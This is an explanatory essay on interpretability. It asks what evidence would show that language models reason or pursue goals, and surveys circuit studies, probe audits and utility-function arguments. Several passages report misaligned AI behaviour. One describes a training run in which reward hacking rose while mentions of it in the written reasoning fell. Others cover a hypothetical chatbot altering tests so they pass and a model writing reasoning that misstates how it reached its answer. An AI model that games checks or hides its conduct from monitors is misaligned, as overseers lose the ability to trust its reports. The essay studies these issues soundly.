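XOR is an extreme case because its two binary inputs have only four combinations, which leaves very little behaviour to test an explanation against. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations. This gives some hope for language models, which do many things with the same units. But as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished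 handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. We don't know how the effects of more tasks and greater size balance out in a language model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes many such ties to overdetermination, where several pathways in a network can each produce the behaviour on their own. More targeted interventions can sometimes separate them. For example, if two circuits can each compute XOR alone, we can disturb only one and see what the whole network does. Deleting everything outside a circuit shows what the circuit can do alone, but it may behave differently when the rest of the network is running.

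### When two explanations are the same

Some of these thousands of explanations may be the same explanation in different places or different notation. Méloux and colleagues count one algorithm located in two groups of units as two incompatible explanations, because each location implies a different causal path. Someone who only wants to know which algorithm the network runs may count them as one.

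In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every model, so they estimate equivalence from samples. To compare two models, they make a variant of each by altering parts that don't affect the task, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then test whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations between them. If the two models share an algorithm, the model's own variant should be closer only about half the time.

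Each round makes this comparison once for each model. If s is the number of times that a model's own variant was closer, over n rounds, the score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left| \frac{s}{n} - 1 \right|$$

If the variants win half the comparisons, s = n and congruity is 1. If they win every comparison, s = 2n and congruity is 0.

To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two use counting. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The method could therefore tell apart models that almost always gave the same answers, and it gave intermediate scores to models with similar algorithms.

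They also tried language models on sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models and Pythia models use different circuits for this task. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. However, two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, for unknown reasons.

A further experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts tokens with how it labels parts of speech. Congruity between the two was 0.48 across all tokens. It was clearly higher when the next token was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, both of which depend heavily on grammar. For articles and prepositions, it was no higher than average. This is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that "predicting the next token" covers different procedures for different tokens, even within one small model.

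Sun and Toneva's method can keep us from mistaking two descriptions of the same algorithm for competing explanations, or from assuming that two models work alike because they give the same answers. Researchers can use it without knowing what the algorithm is, but that also means a high score doesn't explain how either model works. The method also depends on researchers correctly identifying the parts that don't matter, and the 85 XOR circuits show how uncertain that can be.

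### Predicting success on a changed task

Even if we can't prove that an explanation is the only one, we can still test whether it predicts anything new. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested such predictions on five tasks, with two altered versions of each, mainly using an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The price-range task that Geiger, Harding and Icard cite comes from this paper.

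For the price task, researchers had already proposed an algorithm that checks the price against each limit and combines the results. Huang and colleagues used ordinary prompts with prices in dollars to find linear maps for the algorithm's variables. They then changed the currency or added typing errors, which shouldn't affect a model following the algorithm.

To predict whether the model would answer a new prompt correctly, the researchers copied a variable's value from the run on that prompt into runs on old prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the answers then changed as the algorithm required, the model had probably computed the variable correctly, so they predicted a correct answer. They used AUC to compare this method with the model's confidence, measured by its output token probabilities, and with a probe trained to detect correct answers from the activations at the end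 of the prompt.

| Basis for the prediction | Dollar prices | Another currency |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Variables from the algorithm | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe did best on familiar prompts and worst when the currency changed, presumably because it had learned signs of a correct answer that were specific to dollar prices. Across the ten altered tasks, the method based on the algorithm's variables did best in eight and improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84%.

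It did less well where researchers knew little about the mechanism. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the model's confidence was a slightly better guide, scoring 0.810 against 0.785. Questions about law and algebra may have little in common beyond their format, so the proposed algorithm described only how the model chooses an option.

Some variables in the early layers also passed the intervention test, but their values were little help in predicting whether the model would be right. Swapping one of these variables could change the answer almost exactly as the algorithm required. Huang and colleagues think that the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether a variable predicts the model's correctness.

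This check excludes explanations that fit only the examples used to find them. The maps were fixed before anyone tried the new currency, so they had the independent grounding that Putnam's labels lacked. But the comparison included only confidence scores and probes, not a rival algorithm for the price task. One with similar variables might have predicted the model's successes just as well.

### An audit of "this direction encodes honesty"

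Suppose a team announces that a direction in a chatbot's activations encodes honesty. They used pairs of prompts like those in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person, and both continue with the same statement, perhaps about blue whales. Subtracting the average activations gives a direction that identifies the prompt correctly for 97% of new statements. (The team and all of its results are invented.)

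With shuffled labels, accuracy falls to 50%, so the method doesn't separate arbitrary groups of prompts. But on a copy of the chatbot with random weights, accuracy is still 93%. The two prompts contain different words, and a random network can carry traces of those words forward to the statement, so the method may be detecting the word "deceptive".

Testing the direction on new subjects wouldn't settle this. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe for deception that transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, but concedes that the probe may have detected the template that the examples shared. Our team therefore drops the template and collects conversations in which the chatbot either answers truthfully or lies to win a game. A new direction gets 88% right, against 54% for the random network, so it reflects something the chatbot learned.

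A probe labeled as detecting truth could still be detecting something else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if researchers fit a probe only where the model is supposed to tell the truth, the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so more examples of that kind can't show which of the two the probe detects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses cases that can separate them, where a true statement goes against what the user expects. Probes trained on one type of truth worked on other types but did poorly on these cases.

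On cases like these, our team's direction is right only 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It seems to follow what the user expects to hear, which was usually the truth in the team's earlier examples. The chatbot may still represent honesty. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, so the team might find a better direction with more varied data.

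Finally, the team adds its direction to the chatbot's activations during new conversations, and adds random directions of the same length for comparison. The random directions do little, but the team's direction makes the chatbot agree with users more often, including when they are wrong. The team should therefore replace its claim that the direction encodes honesty with the claim that it makes the chatbot more likely to say what the user expects. The team can test the new claim by using the direction to predict which false statements the chatbot will endorse in another language, before looking at its answers.

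## What would show that a model reasons

A system can give good answers without working anything out. The philosopher Ned Block showed this with an imaginary machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers list every possible hour-long conversation and keep those in which the machine's half sounds like an ordinary person. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exact exchange so far and prints its next line. John McCarthy had mentioned such a lookup table in 1956, but Block was the first to analyse it thoroughly.

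Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that a machine that looks up its replies in a table isn't intelligent, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. In his view, two systems could respond identically to anything anyone might say to them and still differ in intelligence. So it doesn't help to ask how the machine would have answered other questions, since the table has sensible replies to those too. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects that the machine's lack of intelligence has to do with its linguistic behaviour, not its processes. People who disagree about whether a chatbot reasons don't need to settle this, because most of them are disagreeing about the process.

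Nobody could build Block's lookup-table machine. Even if the person chose from only 1,000 sentences at each of 20 turns, the table would have to cover 10⁶⁰ conversations. A chatbot that copes with whatever people type is therefore not using a complete table. But a table with 500 entries is enough for full marks on an exam with 500 known questions, and a model whose training text included the exam may have stored something like it.

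### What the claim has to predict

We can say that a model reasons about a question if it works out intermediate results and uses them to reach its answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could first work out that the state is Texas. If it does, something inside the model should represent Texas before the answer appears. Changing that representation to another state, while leaving the prompt alone, should change the answer to that state's capital. The step from state to capital should also work in new questions. A model that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas would not need to identify the state, so we would expect none of these results.

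This is a modest standard, and a pocket calculator that carries digits meets it for addition. Some people will want to reserve "reasoning" for a system that also understands what it is doing. That may be the right use of the word, but they then need to say what else we should expect to observe in such a system. Otherwise "it doesn't really reason" will be compatible with every result, just as "it predicts tokens" is.

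### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for such intermediate results in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement model, a second network that imitates parts of Claude using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. For a single prompt, they traced which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer. They then grouped the important features by hand and labelled each group based on texts that activate it.

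The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by changing the activity of these groups in Claude itself. They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring the effects, which gives the description some support independent of those effects. The method guarantees some of the agreement between diagram and experiment in the network's earlier layers, so the researchers rely mainly on changes in what Claude wrote.

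Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with a group labelled "say a capital" to produce the answer.

| Change inside Claude | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and Claude names other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Claude gives a completion that isn't a capital |
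| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Claude answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers took the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Their swap is the most informative result, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and a stored answer to it would still have been Austin. Association with California may not be enough to explain the answer Sacramento, since California is presumably associated with Los Angeles too. The effect of suppressing "say a capital" suggests that a separate part of the process selects the capital. Swaps also worked with some places that aren't American states, although the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly.

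The memorisation hypothesis was partly right too. The diagram includes direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied. A model may therefore both reason and remember in producing a single answer.

These results contradict one version of the mechanism reading of "it only predicts tokens", that Claude has just stored which word follows this string of words. They don't affect the reading about training history or the output reading, since "Austin" was a probable next token. Claude probably did memorise each link, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but so have people, since nobody can deduce that Austin is the capital of Texas. A memorised sentence doesn't explain how Claude joined the two links.

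### Choosing a rhyme before the line

In another experiment, Claude completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line about a hunger "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written the first word of the new line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected that Claude, which writes one token at a time, would start the line with anything suitable and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

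When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. The features for "rabbit" also helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. So the planned word influenced earlier words in the line as well as the last one. The same kind of change at any other token had no effect on the last word.

They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. One poem began with moonlight, and Claude had rhymed "light" with "night". With "green" activated, the second line ended in a meadow, and with "rabbit" activated, the moon lit a rabbit's path. Neither ending rhymes, so the planned word overrode the rhyme. One line that the researchers list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the features may stand for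 the animal as much as for its name.

The study found planned words in only about half of the poems. Either the replacement model had no features for the planned words in the other half, or Claude doesn't always plan.

This experiment shows that a model can prepare for words it has yet to write, which some people deny because it outputs one token at a time. The model can choose a word about seven words ahead and write towards it, though this is far less than planning an essay. The result is compatible with "merely predicts tokens" as a description of how the model was trained. Human poets choose their words with the rhyme in mind, so a network trained to predict their lines would do better if it worked out the likely rhymes early.

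### How Claude adds

People argue about whether chatbots add by a general procedure or from memorised sums. Researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the answer is near 92. Another works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. Claude has memorised the table for single digits, as most people have, but it doesn't carry the one or look up the whole sum.

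The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995, which Claude predicts. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The original feature is also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45.

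The model uses the same intermediate step in problems with different wording, and altering that step changes the answer in a way we can calculate beforehand. This is better evidence of reasoning than a correct sum. Intermediate results can also have more than one use. When Claude is given (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards writing "9", but they also contribute to a further step that produces 27.

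### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They published the cases that worked and describe these as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. So we can't use the study to estimate how often Claude reasons. We also can't conclude that Claude doesn't reason about the other prompts, since the method may have missed the steps.

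The diagram misses some of Claude's computation. The replacement model imitates how Claude processes information at each token, but it reuses Claude's pattern of attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens, without explaining it. When Claude had to give the opposite of "small", a crucial interaction seemed to take place through attention, so the diagram couldn't show it. Even a complicated diagram is a simplification, and the researchers simplified it further by grouping features. Testing the diagram by making changes in Claude itself guards against describing only the replacement model, but a different grouping might have passed the same tests.

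### Arguments from failures to generalise

Critics of the claim that models reason often point to the problems they get wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anybody else's. The tutor should suspect that the student cheated or memorised the questions. Applied to a model, the argument runs as follows:

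1. If a model has some capacity, it should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at a task of this type.
3. The capacity is therefore no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

The conclusion is suitably cautious, since it only lowers our confidence. The first premise is too strong, because people sometimes fail at tasks they are able to do. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows and can do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A tired or distracted speaker makes grammatical mistakes but still knows the grammar. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models, whose performance may suffer from a task's extra demands or from interference between mechanisms.

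The usual example is that models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". A tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the network doesn't receive the letters one by one. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception. The comparison seems partly right, but GPT-4's near-perfect spelling shows that it had some information about the letters. Blaming tokenization for the error is most convincing when it leads to a further prediction, for instance that the model will count correctly if someone types the letters with spaces between them.

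People also make systematic mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Smaller and earlier language models often did the same. Models in 2024 had trouble with changed versions of a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured boy, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models kept giving it when the changed riddle said that the mother had died or that the surgeon was a man. Grzankowski and colleagues think that these models matched the question too quickly to a familiar answer, as people do with the Moses question, though they accept that people are less easily fooled by this riddle.

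The parallel routes in Claude suggest how this could happen. If a model has both a memorised shortcut and a route through intermediate results, the two will give the same answer to the familiar version of a puzzle but may give different answers to an altered one. The shortcut might then determine the model's answer even though the model could have worked out the right one. Nobody has shown that this caused the error in the surgeon puzzle, but researchers could test it by suppressing the shortcut.

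These replies answer objections to the claim that a model reasons, but they give us no reason to believe it. If we use them to blame every failure on performance while crediting every success to competence, the claim fits any set of results and explains nothing. Its defenders need to say in advance which conditions should make a model fail, and the failures should stop when those conditions are removed.

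Grzankowski and colleagues point out that critics also need to say how new a task has to be, and that their answer should allow for how much people, too, depend on having seen similar problems. Changing the names in a puzzle may leave it so close to the training text that success shows little, whereas a completely new kind of problem may require other abilities as well. The two sides also have to agree on how closely a model must resemble a person. People tend to feel discomfort when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but it isn't obvious that a system without that discomfort has no beliefs.

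### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out reasoning before they answer. The written steps can work as intermediate results, but they may not be the steps that produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But they found the same features as before, which estimated the rough sum and computed the last digit in parallel. Claude had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had learned to add in some other way. Claude gave this explanation after its answer, so it might not be a fair test of reasoning that comes before an answer. In another case, though, Claude started with a target answer and worked backwards to invent an intermediate value that would lead to it. Working backwards is arguably reasoning too, but someone reading the text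 would have been wrong about how Claude had reasoned.

Training can widen the gap. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main ones in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

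| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Counting mentions of hacking would have suggested that this model was cheating less than half as often, when it was probably cheating more. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the written reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, although the evidence comes from a small run that wasn't part of any production model. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

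The written reasoning was still informative, mentioning almost nine in ten hacks at the start and more than six in ten at the end. A mention of something the training discouraged is much better evidence than an omission. The unmentioned hacks don't show that the model wasn't reasoning, since it must have found them through some computation that didn't appear in the text.

We should treat a step in a model's written reasoning as a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer, much as Lindsey and colleagues treated their diagrams. If someone changes a number halfway through the reasoning and the answer changes to match, the model was using that number. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the step, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. We would need a further test to tell which.

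### A proof that nobody had written

The programmers of Block's machine have to know which replies are sensible before they can store them. In November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced an answer that nobody had known. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved the conjecture, which had been open since 2008.

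The conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. PSI gives this example:

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

The influence of a bit measures how much f depends on it. We calculate it by flipping the bit, squaring the change in f, and averaging over all possible inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02. The influence of x₂ is also 0.02, for the same reason.

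In this example, one bit clearly matters most. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that there is always a bit that matters a fair amount, however many bits there are:

$$\max_i \text{Inf}_i(f) \geq \text{a fixed power of } \frac{v}{d}$$

Here v is the variance of f, and d is its degree, the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term. The two had already shown that, if the claim holds, a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions about random data would not get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs, except on a small fraction of inputs.

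The AI system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture can't have retrieved a known proof, because there wasn't one. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an attempt from 2019 turned out to be wrong, so a system that copied the existing literature might have copied a mistake. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted the new proof, and human experts have gone through it and understood it.

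The system could still have retrieved the ingredients. PSI credits earlier ideas by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others, and four researchers at Stanford had proved a special case of the result about quantum computers in August. The Stanford researchers say that the proof "draws on and extends several lines of work". Mathematicians also build on earlier ideas, so this is hardly an objection. The ingredients look less familiar in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem, that OpenAI had released in October. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on that problem for many years, describes the proof's central device in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, as completely new and "some crazy recursive construction".

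Both proofs contradict the view that a model can only stitch together text at random from what it has seen. Suppose a proof took 1,000 steps, with two plausible options at each. There would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible sequences, far too many to try. Lean can reject an invalid step, but a valid step may not help complete the proof, so something in the system must have been good at choosing useful steps.

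We don't know how the proof was found. PSI's system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, using many attempts by instances of the model within PSI's own software. Aaronson doesn't know how much the software contributed and how much the model did. The model may have found the main idea almost at once, or the software may have organised a long search in which most attempts failed. The proof is equally good evidence for both. It is also consistent with "it only predicts tokens" as a description of the model's output.

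Shanahan thought that we could fully trust a bare model's arguments only by reverse engineering the model. A proof checker such as Lean provides another way, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was produced. For the same reason, we learn little from the proof about the model's mechanism. The lemmas are intermediate results on paper, and Lean would reject the proof if a necessary one were removed. To find out whether the model itself used them as intermediate steps, as Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas, researchers would have to change a lemma partway through a run or examine the network while it worked.

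## What would show that a model has a goal

PSI's system worked on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture until it had a proof. Saying that its goal was to prove the conjecture can explain as little as saying that "it predicts tokens", though it is a natural description and seems to tell us more.

To make claims about goals precise, researchers often describe a goal as a utility function, which is a rule that gives a score to each possible outcome. A system pursues the goal if it takes the action with the highest expected score. But we can write a utility function like this for any system.

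### A goal for everything

Let h be everything that has happened to a system so far, and let a be something it might do next. We can then define

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system does } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A rock on a hillside stays where it is until someone kicks it, and then it rolls. The function gives a score of 1 for staying put before the kick and 1 for rolling after it, so the rock always gets the highest possible score. A chatbot that answers "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France also scores 1. If it had answered "Lyon", we would have given the 1 to "Lyon". (When the software picks tokens at random, we can count the random numbers as part of h.)

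Unlike Putnam's labels, which covered seven minutes of one rock's history, this function covers what a system would do in every situation, so it even satisfies the counterfactual requirement. But we can't write it down until we know what the system does, so we can't use it to predict anything. It also exists whether or not the chatbot has goals, so saying that the chatbot "maximises a utility function" is not evidence either way.

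The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this function in a 2018 post to criticise what people inferred from coherence arguments. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink they prefer. After three swaps, they have their original drink back and three fewer pennies. According to coherence arguments, anyone who avoids all such losses will act as if maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average score. Some people inferred from this that a very capable AI would relentlessly pursue some goal.

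Shah replied that a robot that only twitches also maximises a utility function, and that nobody can exploit it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument that maximising a utility function doesn't show that a system has a goal, because every behaviour maximises some utility function but not every behaviour is directed at a goal. According to the comment, this is correct but misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Another reply, AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that others noticed before Shah that any behaviour fits some utility function.

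The claim that a system maximises a utility function becomes informative if we limit what the function can depend on. If it can depend only on how much money someone ends up with, a person who pays three pennies to end up back where they started is not maximising it. But then we need a reason to think that the system is pursuing that outcome rather than another. Shah agreed that people would probably build AI systems with goals, but thought that this followed from facts about those people, not from a theorem.

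We could also require the utility function to be simple, though there is a proof that simplicity isn't enough. *bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* suggests that expected utility theory predicts little or nothing unless we combine it with some notion of complexity. A simplicity requirement would exclude a utility function that just lists everything a chatbot would ever do.

### Preferences and mistakes

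Suppose someone asks a chatbot to fix a program, and it alters the program's tests so that they pass. It could have done the same thing because its goal was to make the tests pass and this was an efficient way to do it, or because its goal was a working program and it misunderstood what the tests were for.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for people, but the mathematics applies to chatbots too. They split an agent into a reward function R, which represents its preferences, and a planner p, which turns preferences into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. If π is the behaviour, a pair fits when

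$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because we can choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

They then ask whether we could choose the simplest pair, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. These three pairs are all very simple once we have a description of the behaviour:

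| Preferences | Planner |
|---|---|
| Score 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the highest score |
| Score −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the lowest score |
| Score everything 0 | Do whatever the agent does, regardless of the scores |

The preferences in the top row are the all-purpose utility function again. No pair can be much simpler than the behaviour, because you can work out the behaviour from the pair. These three pairs contain almost nothing beyond the behaviour, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of what someone wants and where they go wrong will be more complex.

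We can't use simplicity even to decide whether an agent wants something or wants to avoid it. One hypothesis is that the chatbot wants a working program and is fairly good at getting what it wants. If we reverse both parts, the chatbot wants a broken program and is fairly good at getting the opposite of what it wants. The reversed hypothesis predicts exactly the same behaviour, and its description is only slightly longer.

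How simple a description is depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann call some of these results "semi-formal". They conclude that we need assumptions about preferences or planning that we can't infer from behaviour alone. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

Besides observing a neural network's behaviour, we can also examine its internals. Researchers could look for a part of the chatbot that represents passing tests and change it to represent something else, as Lindsey and colleagues changed a model's representation of Texas to one of California. If the chatbot then took suitable steps towards the new outcome, it would be hard to argue that it had no preferences and was just producing fixed behaviour.

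### Dennett's lectern

The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined someone claiming that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern's behaviour fits this claim perfectly, but Dennett objected that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and had made up its beliefs and desires to match. In his view, we are justified in saying that a system has goals when this helps us predict what it will do.

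We can often predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its code. A list of its moves in every possible position would be more accurate, but far too long to use. In the 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Dennett argued that a pattern in data is real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. The description can contain some errors, so a goal can be a real pattern in a system's behaviour even if the system sometimes acts against it.

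Allowing a description some errors helps with part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. They consider only pairs that reproduce the behaviour exactly, so every pair has to include all of the behaviour's complexity. If we want a short description that is right most of the time, "it wants to win and plays well" may be more accurate than any description of the same length that doesn't mention a goal.

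It doesn't help with the reversed pair, since "it wants to lose and is very bad at losing" is about as short and makes the same predictions. Dennett excludes descriptions like this by assuming that a system with goals is mostly rational. That seems reasonable for a chess program, but it is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say we need, and we can't infer it from the program's moves.

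### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure is the improvement in our predictions when we assume that a system is pursuing a certain goal, compared with guessing at random. For a single decision with n options, we can write it as

$$\text{MEG}_U = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta U(d, s)}$$

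MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The situation is s, what the system does is d, and U(d, s) is the utility we expect from doing d in s. The model π_β assigns higher probability to options with higher utility. It gives every option the same probability when β is 0, and predicts that the system will almost always choose the best option when β is large. We use the β that best predicts the system's behavior, so a clumsy system can still count as having a goal.

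Their example is a mouse with cheese on either its left or its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives this a probability of 80%. The average log probability it gives to the mouse's moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

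Suppose a mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. Assuming that it wants cheese doesn't improve our predictions, so it scores 0. But if the utility function can depend on the movement itself, we can give 1 point for going left, and the mouse scores 0.69. The all-purpose function gives the maximum score to any predictable system with more than one option. The rock still scores 0, because it has only one option and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The measure is informative only if we decide beforehand which outcomes the function can depend on, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

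MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. However, a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same 0.69 as one that always finds it. They suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance. This would distinguish the two mice, but we would still be assuming that neither is trying to do the opposite of what it does.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked how fully a model uses its abilities when someone gives it a goal. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, so they estimated each model's abilities from smaller tasks. The score is the model's improvement over random choices, divided by the improvement it could make by fully using its abilities. For example, if random choices would produce a 15 cm tower, and the model could build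 a 17 cm tower but builds a 16 cm one, its score is 0.5.

In one task, the model had three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were imprecise, so it needed to take several to do the task carefully. Most models were reasonably good at estimating a block's height when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was part of a larger one, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to fully using their abilities. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, and left out reasoning models because those models often made up the results of their own actions.

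A low score doesn't show that a model has no goal. A model that takes two measurements and stops may be making a poor effort to build a high tower, or it may be trying to finish quickly and succeeding. To tell which, we could make measuring faster or slower and see whether the number of measurements changes.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that an agent may fail because it lacks ability. The paper tests an agent in altered environments and with more than one goal, then uses probes to look for information about the goal in the agent's activations. As with parts of speech in ELMo, finding the information doesn't show that the agent uses it.

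### What a capable agent has to know

To pursue a goal over several steps, a system has to choose actions that have the right consequences, so we might expect it to contain some knowledge of those consequences. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, any agent that does well enough at a wide range of many-step goals contains a model of its environment, in the sense that we can recover the model from the agent's choices.

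Suppose pressing a lever sometimes opens a door, and we want to know how often the agent expects this to happen. We let it choose between two goals for its next 100 presses: the door opens at most 20 times, or it opens more than 20 times. We then repeat the choice with higher numbers in place of 20. If the agent prefers "more than" until the number reaches about 30 and "at most" after that, it is acting as if the door opens about 30% of the time. We can do the same for every action in every situation to build up a model of what the agent expects its actions to do. Our estimates get better as the goals get longer and the agent makes fewer mistakes. An agent whose goals take only a single step doesn't need such a model.

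The theorem doesn't show how the agent encodes the 30%. We infer that number from the agent's choices, so it needn't be in any particular unit or direction inside the agent. A table that listed a good choice for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem, just as Block's machine could hold a sensible conversation. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether an agent works out consequences or looks up what to do. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, which a chatbot usually can't.

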